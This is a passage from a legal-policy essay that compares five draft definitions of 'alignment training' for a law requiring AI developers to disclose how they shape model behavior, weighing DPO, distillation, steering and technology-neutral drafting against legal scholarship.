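Draft 4 turns on a measured change:

> "Alignment training" means any process that changes a model's responses to at least 5 percent of the regulator's 1,000 test requests. A response changes if the model refuses where it used to comply, complies where it used to refuse, or gives different advice.

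Draft 5 combines several approaches:

> (a) "Alignment training" means any process a developer uses to shape how a model behaves, including what it refuses and what it values. It also means any process that the developer knows, or would know from reasonable testing, has substantially changed that behavior.
>
> (b) Examples as of December 2026 are reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, direct preference optimization, training on rubric scores or automatic checks, on-policy distillation, filtering of pre-training text, and activation steering. Any other process counts if it meets paragraph (a). Compressing a model or teaching it a new language does not count unless it substantially changes the model's behavior.
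>
> (c) The developer must state who or what judged the model's outputs or selected the examples it learned from, and who instructed those judges; what the process rewarded or encouraged; and how the developer checked the result. The developer must update the statement when an answer changes.
>
> (d) The agency must revise the examples every year. If a revision is more than six months late, paragraph (b) lapses and the rest stays in force.

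### Nine methods and two controls

A developer might want its chatbot to send people with worrying symptoms to a doctor instead of guessing at a diagnosis. It could use any of the nine methods that developers have used or studied since 2017. For instance, it could train the chatbot with verifiable rewards, using a short program to check that every answer about chest pain tells the user to get medical help. Or it could filter the pre-training text by removing forum posts in which strangers diagnose each other. The disclosure duty should cover all nine methods, because the public has the same interest in the chatbot's medical caution whichever method produced it.

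The last two rows of the table describe changes the duty should not cover. In one, the developer makes the chatbot faster by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. In the other, the developer uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the chatbot Welsh.

| Process | 1: Mechanism | 2: List | 3: Purpose | 4: Measured change | 5: Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Covered | Covered | Covered | If enough answers change | Covered |
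| DPO | Arguable | Covered | Covered | If enough answers change | Covered |
| Constitutional AI | Second stage only | Covered | Covered | If enough answers change | Covered |
| Direct scoring by an AI judge | Arguable | Covered | Covered | If enough answers change | Covered |
| Verifiable rewards | Not covered | Arguable | Covered | If enough answers change | Covered |
| Rubric scores from an AI judge | Arguable | Covered | Covered | If enough answers change | Covered |
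| On-policy distillation | Not covered | Arguable | Covered | If enough answers change | Covered |
| Filtering of pre-training text | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | No earlier model to compare | Covered |
| Activation steering | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | If enough answers change | Covered |
| *Storing weights in fewer bits* | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | If enough answers change | Only if behavior changes substantially |
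| *Teaching the chatbot Welsh* | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | If enough answers change | Only if behavior changes substantially |

Draft 5 does well partly because its list names the methods in the table. A fairer test would use a method nobody has invented yet, and then only paragraph (a) would help.

### Whether DPO has a reward model

The hardest cell in the table is DPO under Draft 1. A regulator could argue that a chatbot trained with DPO is itself a reward model. The subtitle of the paper that introduced DPO calls the language model "secretly a reward model". The draft defines a reward model as one trained to predict which outputs judges prefer, and DPO adjusts the chatbot until its implicit rewards predict the judges' choices, so the chatbot fits the definition almost word for word. The draft also doesn't require the reward model to be separate from the chatbot.

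The developer would answer that outputs can earn scores "from" a reward model only if one model writes them and another scores them. A DPO run has no separate scorer that the developer could switch off, sell or show to an inspector. The regulator could reply that the training software computes implicit rewards for every pair of answers, which is a form of scoring. The regulator has the slightly better case on this point, because the chatbot meets the statute's own definition of a reward model.

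But Draft 1 also requires reinforcement learning. The regulator could argue that DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF. The developer could reply that the same paper presents DPO as a way to avoid reinforcement learning, and that in ordinary DPO the chatbot learns from a fixed set of pairs without trying out new answers. The developer should win this argument, and therefore the case. If the draft had said "reinforcement learning or a reward model", the regulator would have needed to win only the reward model argument. Florida's legislature changed the reach of its autodialer law with the same kind of switch between "and" and "or".

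A drafter could settle the matter by adding "separate" before "reward model", which would deliberately exclude DPO from the duty. Naming DPO would bring it in but still leave out distillation and steering.

AI judges raise a similar problem. A developer can prompt an ordinary chatbot to score each answer from 0 to 10, then use the scores as rewards. Many engineers would call that chatbot a reward model because it supplies the reward. Under the draft's definition it probably isn't one, since nobody trained it to predict judges' preferences. So a developer could avoid Draft 1's disclosure duty by replacing its reward model with a prompted chatbot.

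### How a court might read an old statute

The answer for DPO could also depend on when the statute passed. *The Technology Canon* (Finnegan, 2024) proposes a rule for judges applying old laws to new technology. If a technology "fairly falls within the scope of a statute" but differs materially from what existed when the law passed, the court should read the law in light of the "mischief" it addressed, meaning the problem that led to it. Finnegan prefers this to asking what legislators would have thought about an invention they could not imagine. The rule also directs judges to focus on what a technology does rather than on its inner workings.

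If Draft 1 had become law in 2022, the mischief it addressed would have been that the public could not tell whose judgements shaped a chatbot. DPO appeared the next year and uses the same judgements for the same end, so the canon would help the regulator. If Draft 1 became law in December 2026, the canon would not apply, because DPO would already be more than three years old. A court might even infer that the legislature knew about DPO and chose to leave it out.

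The canon does not bring on-policy distillation within Draft 1, because the wording does not fairly cover a method with neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It is more useful for Draft 2, whose "similar technique" catch-all gives no test of similarity. On-policy distillation resembles RLHF in the respect relevant to the mischief, because somebody's judgements reach the chatbot through the teacher model and its rubric, even though the two methods look quite different to an engineer. The argument is weaker for activation steering, because "similar technique" follows a list made up entirely of training methods, and a court would probably read it as another kind of training.

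American judges have not adopted the canon as a general rule, and the autodialer ruling shows how closely they may stick to a statute's words. A legislature can instead give courts its own instruction on changing technology. Drafting slides from CIAJ (2016), a Canadian institute for the administration of justice, reproduce an interpretation clause that lets courts allow for changes in technology since an Act passed, "only in so far as its text, purpose and context permit". Because of that limit, the clause would not fix Draft 1 either.

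Draft 2 also covers the Welsh lessons, because they are supervised fine-tuning and the draft applies to fine-tuning for any purpose. Greenberg, a copyright scholar, has proposed replacing copyright law's neutral wording with specific categories of technology. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, replies that this would replace one unclear boundary with "a plethora of penumbrae", since every category has its own unclear boundary. Draft 2 has four named techniques and a catch-all, and lawyers could argue about what each one covers.

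### Purpose without a guilty mind

Draft 3 requires proof of intent, but that intent is easier to prove than the intent in Tennessee's proposed felony. The regulator only has to show that the developer ran the training to shape the chatbot's behavior in some way, not that it wanted the chatbot to flatter people. Few developers would deny that an RLHF run had that purpose. The published description might still omit the flattery, because the developer would describe the behavior it was aiming for.

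Draft 3 does not cover unintended side effects of training that had another aim. If a developer trains a model only on mathematics and the model also becomes more likely to give medical diagnoses, Draft 3 requires no disclosure. The effect test in Draft 5 requires disclosure if the change is substantial and reasonable testing would reveal it.

Draft 3's other weakness is the word "training". *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* argues that a law that names no technology can still rest on "an image of a particular technology", which becomes visible only when new technologies appear. The image behind Draft 3 is of a developer that adjusts a model's weights and then releases the model. Activation steering does not fit this image because it leaves the weights unchanged. Filtering pre-training text fits awkwardly, because the developer would say that it ran pre-training to give the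 model general ability and merely chose the text with care.

Draft 5 avoids this by using the word "process", but that makes its label slightly odd, because few people would call steering "training". It also covers a system prompt that a developer writes to make its model more cautious. Including system prompts is defensible, since they can change behavior as much as training does and a developer can disclose one by publishing it. But a legislature that wants a definition this broad should probably call the defined term "behavior shaping".

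### What a fixed test measures

Draft 4 could miss the medical example, even though it seems the most objective. If only 30 of the regulator's 1,000 requests concern symptoms, a developer could change the chatbot's advice on all 30 and have nothing to disclose, because only 3 percent of the responses would have changed.

It could also show changes where there were none. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may give different advice on different days. Suppose an untouched model gives different advice for 4 percent of requests. Comparing two sets of its answers to the 1,000 requests would show about 40 changed responses on average. About one comparison in 15 would show 50 or more, which Draft 4 would classify as alignment training. The regulator could reduce the problem by collecting several answers to each request, but this would multiply the cost of the test.

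A developer could avoid the duty by splitting its training into smaller runs. Ten runs that each change 4 percent of the responses might together change as many as 40 percent, yet no single run would reach the threshold. Comparing each new version with the last one the developer reported on would fix this. It would not help when the developer filters pre-training text, because the resulting model has no earlier version. The developer would have to pre-train a second model on the unfiltered text to find out whether it had a duty to disclose.

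Storing weights in fewer bits could also meet the threshold, since the rounding can change some answers. If it made the chatbot noticeably less willing to recommend a doctor, it would be reasonable to require disclosure, because people would want to know. But a developer shouldn't have to write an alignment report because 50 trivial pieces of advice shifted. Draft 5 therefore requires a substantial change, though lawyers will disagree about what counts as substantial.

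In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) shows why better wording can't remove every problem of this kind. In her example, a rule that all vehicles must have anti-lock brakes favors one technology, while a rule that vehicles must stop within a set distance on a wet road treats all existing brakes fairly. But if somebody invented a car that had poor brakes and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit, it would break the second rule even though it would save lives. The drafter can keep making the goal more general until the statute reads "All must act so as to preserve human life", which would give a car manufacturer almost no guidance.

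Bennett Moses advises drafting at the highest level of generality that still works in practice. For disclosure, "developers must be open with the public" is too general and "developers must describe their reward models" is too specific. Paragraph (a) of Draft 5 falls between them. She also suggests defining a general term and adding a non-exclusive list of examples, as paragraph (b) does.

Bennett Moses concludes that agencies and courts have to do the rest. Because American courts have deferred less to agencies since *Loper Bright*, Draft 5 gives its agency express power over the examples. The agency still couldn't extend the statute to anything that isn't a "model" or anyone who isn't a "developer". Bennett Moses gives an example of the same limit, in which an agency with power over vehicles could do nothing about safe travel by other means.

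### What neutrality is supposed to achieve

All this assumes that a technology-neutral definition is desirable, and legal scholars disagree about that. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found people using the term in several senses and asked whether neutrality was really "as desirable as motherhood and apple pie". Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, had separated the aims behind neutrality, which Crootof and Ard summarize in *Structuring Techlaw*: achieving a particular effect, treating equivalent activities alike, avoiding discrimination between technologies with similar effects, and writing a law that lasts.

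These aims can favor different drafts. Draft 4 focuses on effects, but it treats developers unequally if the regulator's requests suit one of them. Draft 3 treats RLHF and DPO alike and should last well. Equal treatment probably matters most for a disclosure duty, because a developer should not be able to avoid disclosure through its choice of training method.

*Technological Neutrality* (Craig, 2016) makes a similar distinction in copyright law: a court can apply a statute's words to every technology in the same way, look for the same practical effect, or ask what would serve the law's purpose. A disclosure form that required every developer to report how often its annotators agreed would be neutral only in the first sense, because a developer with an AI judge could leave the answer blank. Asking who or what judged the outputs gets equivalent answers from developers that use annotators and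 those that use an AI judge. Asking who instructed the AI judge serves the law's purpose, which is to show the public whose judgements count.

Koops sees the main difficulty as a trade-off between a law that lasts and a law that gives people certainty now. How to handle it depends on the goal of the law, how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need certainty. One of his solutions is to mix abstract and concrete rules and evaluate them periodically, which is close to Draft 5. The concrete rules matter especially to small companies. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), these companies easily understand a rule that names a component but may have to guess which technology will satisfy a performance standard. A startup that uses DPO can find the method named in paragraph (b) and doesn't need to read further.

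### The case for laws that expire

Paul Ohm, a law professor, defends technology-specific laws on government surveillance in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). He wants lawmakers to treat technological neutrality as a choice, not a principle. US law once defined a pen register as a device that recorded the numbers dialed on a telephone line. In 2001 Congress broadened the definition to cover all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", whatever the technology.

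Ohm thinks the older kind of wording had an advantage because surveillance laws written for a specific technology act as a "technology sunset". They expire when the technology changes rather than on an arbitrary date, and the executive branch then has to go back to Congress. From at least 2006, for example, officials pressed Congress to change a law that made it much harder to monitor foreigners' messages on fiber-optic cables than on satellite links. They got a temporary change in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in 2008, after Congress had debated the matter.

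This argument works less well for Draft 1. Intelligence officials went to Congress because the old law stood in their way. If a disclosure duty expires because developers have stopped using reward models, the developers have no reason to ask for a new law. The chatbot's users lose out, but they are numerous and unorganized and may not realize that the disclosures have stopped. Crootof and Ard argue more generally that companies will organize to change a rule that wrongly restricts their technology, but nobody is as likely to organize when a rule wrongly leaves a technology unregulated.

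That is a reason to err on the broad side in a disclosure duty, within limits. Crootof and Ard also warn that overly broad laws may go unenforced and can make it harder to pass better ones. Broad wording also shifts power from the legislature to whoever applies the law. Here the developer applies it first, by deciding privately whether its latest process counts. The dated examples in Draft 5 take that decision away from developers for the known methods.

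Draft 5 applies Ohm's idea only to the examples. If the agency neglects them, they lapse, but the general duty survives. The deadline also addresses one of Greenberg's criticisms, that legislators wrongly assume a neutral law needs no updating. A lapse would leave small developers with somewhat less certainty, but that would be better than a court in 2032 treating a list from 2026 as a guide to current practice.

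Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, would not pass a new statute. He argues that lawmakers tend to panic about new technologies and write brittle rules that protect established companies, and that general laws on harm, contracts and fraud are usually enough. His example is Mississippi's age-verification law for social media, after which the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

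General law is a poor substitute for this duty. Fraud law can punish a developer that lies about its training, but it seldom forces a developer that has said nothing to disclose it, and a user who never learns how a chatbot came to give bad medical advice will find it hard to sue. Dickinson's worry about small companies is more persuasive. Draft 5 is the longest draft and requires the most of developers, so a legislature might reasonably limit it to large ones or provide a one-page form.

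### Schuett's six requirements

Schuett lists six requirements for a legal definition. It should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, practicable with the information normally available, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. The table rates the drafts against these requirements and uses "debatable" where a good lawyer could argue either side. Schuett describes his own ratings of AI definitions as necessarily subjective, and the ratings in the table are no less subjective.

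| Requirement | 1: Mechanism | 2: List | 3: Purpose | 4: Measured change | 5: Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids over-inclusion | Yes | No | Yes | No | Debatable |
| Avoids under-inclusion | No | Debatable | Debatable | No | Yes |
| Precise | Debatable | Debatable | Debatable | Yes | Debatable |
| Understandable | No | No | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Debatable | Debatable | Debatable |
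| Flexible | No | Debatable | Yes | Debatable | Yes |

Draft 1 would score best on precision for RLHF, but it loses that rating because of DPO and AI judges. A technical term is precise only to the extent that engineers agree on what it means. Draft 3 scores well, but a regulator would need the developer's internal records to apply it to a borderline case. Draft 5 gets four "debatable" ratings, mostly because of the words "substantially" and "reasonable".

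The requirements differ in legal weight. Schuett traces precision and understandability to the principle of legal certainty in the EU and the vagueness doctrine in the United States, but treats practicability and flexibility only as good legislative practice. A court can strike down a law because nobody can understand it, but a law that is merely out of date usually remains in force.

### Asking about roles

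Paragraph (c) of Draft 5 has predecessors in research on documentation. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed that developers document what a system is optimizing for and the assumptions behind that choice, and revise the document as the system changes after release. One of their worked examples was Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

A year later, Casper and colleagues published a more detailed disclosure list for RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They wanted developers to tell the public or auditors how they selected and trained the human evaluators, what type of feedback they collected, and how they checked its quality and consistency. They also wanted developers to disclose the loss function used to fit the reward model, an evaluation of the reward model, and plans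 for monitoring the finished system and correcting its failures.

The list described well what an outsider needed to know about RLHF, but DPO had appeared about two months before it, so the questions about the reward model were already going out of date. With on-policy distillation, a developer could truthfully leave most of the questions about feedback blank too. The broader question in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, about what a system optimizes for, has lasted better. But it has the same gap as the similar question in the EU's Annex XI, because a developer using distillation could answer with only "closeness to the teacher".

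Draft 5 requires the developer to disclose the roles that people and programs played. In the medical example, a developer using distillation might report that a teacher model judged the answers, that five employees wrote its rubric with advice from two doctors, that the rubric favored sending people with chest pain to a doctor, and that the company tested the result on 500 new questions about symptoms. A developer using verifiable rewards would report that a program judged the answers and an engineer decided what the program would accept. A developer that filtered pre-training text would name whoever wrote the rules for removing documents. The draft mentions examples as well as outputs to cover this last case.

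The role questions lose some useful detail. Casper and colleagues' question about consistency between evaluators could reveal that people disagreed on half of the answers, whereas a developer might respond to "how did you check the result?" with a single test score. The agency could add specific questions for particular methods when it revises the examples. The role questions also don't identify the original human evaluators if the judge is a model trained on human comparisons that another company collected. The developer may not know who those people were, and the most the law can reasonably require is that the developer name the model and say that it doesn't know.

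Draft 5 borrows another strength of *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, its provision for updates. Under paragraph (c), OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT would have required a new answer about what the process rewarded.

### Why a crime needs a tighter definition

A legislature should not copy Draft 5 into its criminal code. Criminal law requires fair notice, which means people must be able to find out in advance what the law forbids. The 1926 vagueness decision that Schuett quotes concerned an Oklahoma law that punished contractors on public projects for paying less than the current daily wage in the locality. The US Supreme Court objected that neither the wage nor the locality was clear enough to base a crime on.

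"Substantially changed" and "reasonable testing" have the same weakness. They are tolerable in a disclosure law because a developer that is unsure can publish more than required, or ask the agency and correct its statement later. But a person facing prison cannot correct a finished training run. Worse, honest people may give up lawful safety research because they cannot tell whether it is a crime.

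Catch-alls such as "any other similar technique" are a particular problem in criminal law because they invite extension by analogy. Crootof and Ard note that, under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the definition of a crime "shall not be extended by analogy" and conduct must have been a crime when it took place. National rules differ, but the reasoning applies widely. An agency could still add methods to a criminal law's list if the legislature had given it that power, but adding a method in 2028 should not criminalize its use in 2027.

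A tighter definition does not have to name a technique. The drafter can leave the method open and narrow the result and the state of mind instead:

> It is an offense to change a model, by any method, with the intent that it give users working instructions for making a nerve agent.

This covers a developer who uses RLHF, distillation or a steering vector for that purpose. It doesn't cover the quarry engineer who clicks thumbs-up on an explanation of blasting charges, or a developer whose model becomes dangerous by accident. Most people can understand it without knowing how a language model works. Requiring intent also helps with fair notice, because someone deliberately building a source of nerve agent recipes should expect the law to apply. The effect test from Draft 5 should not be used here, since it would punish people for what they failed to notice.

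The narrow wording will sometimes mean a light punishment for harmful conduct. Finnegan recalls Captain Midnight, who broke into HBO's satellite signal in 1986 to protest its subscription prices. Prosecutors could charge him only with a misdemeanor for transmitting without a license. Congress then made it a felony to interfere with a communications satellite, but the new law could apply only to later offenses.

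A legislature could still attach criminal penalties to the disclosure duty, but reserve them for developers that knowingly publish false statements, such as claiming that doctors had judged the chatbot's answers when no doctor had seen them. Such a case would hardly depend on the meaning of "alignment training." A developer that misreads the definition should first get a notice to correct its statement, and then a fine if it refuses.
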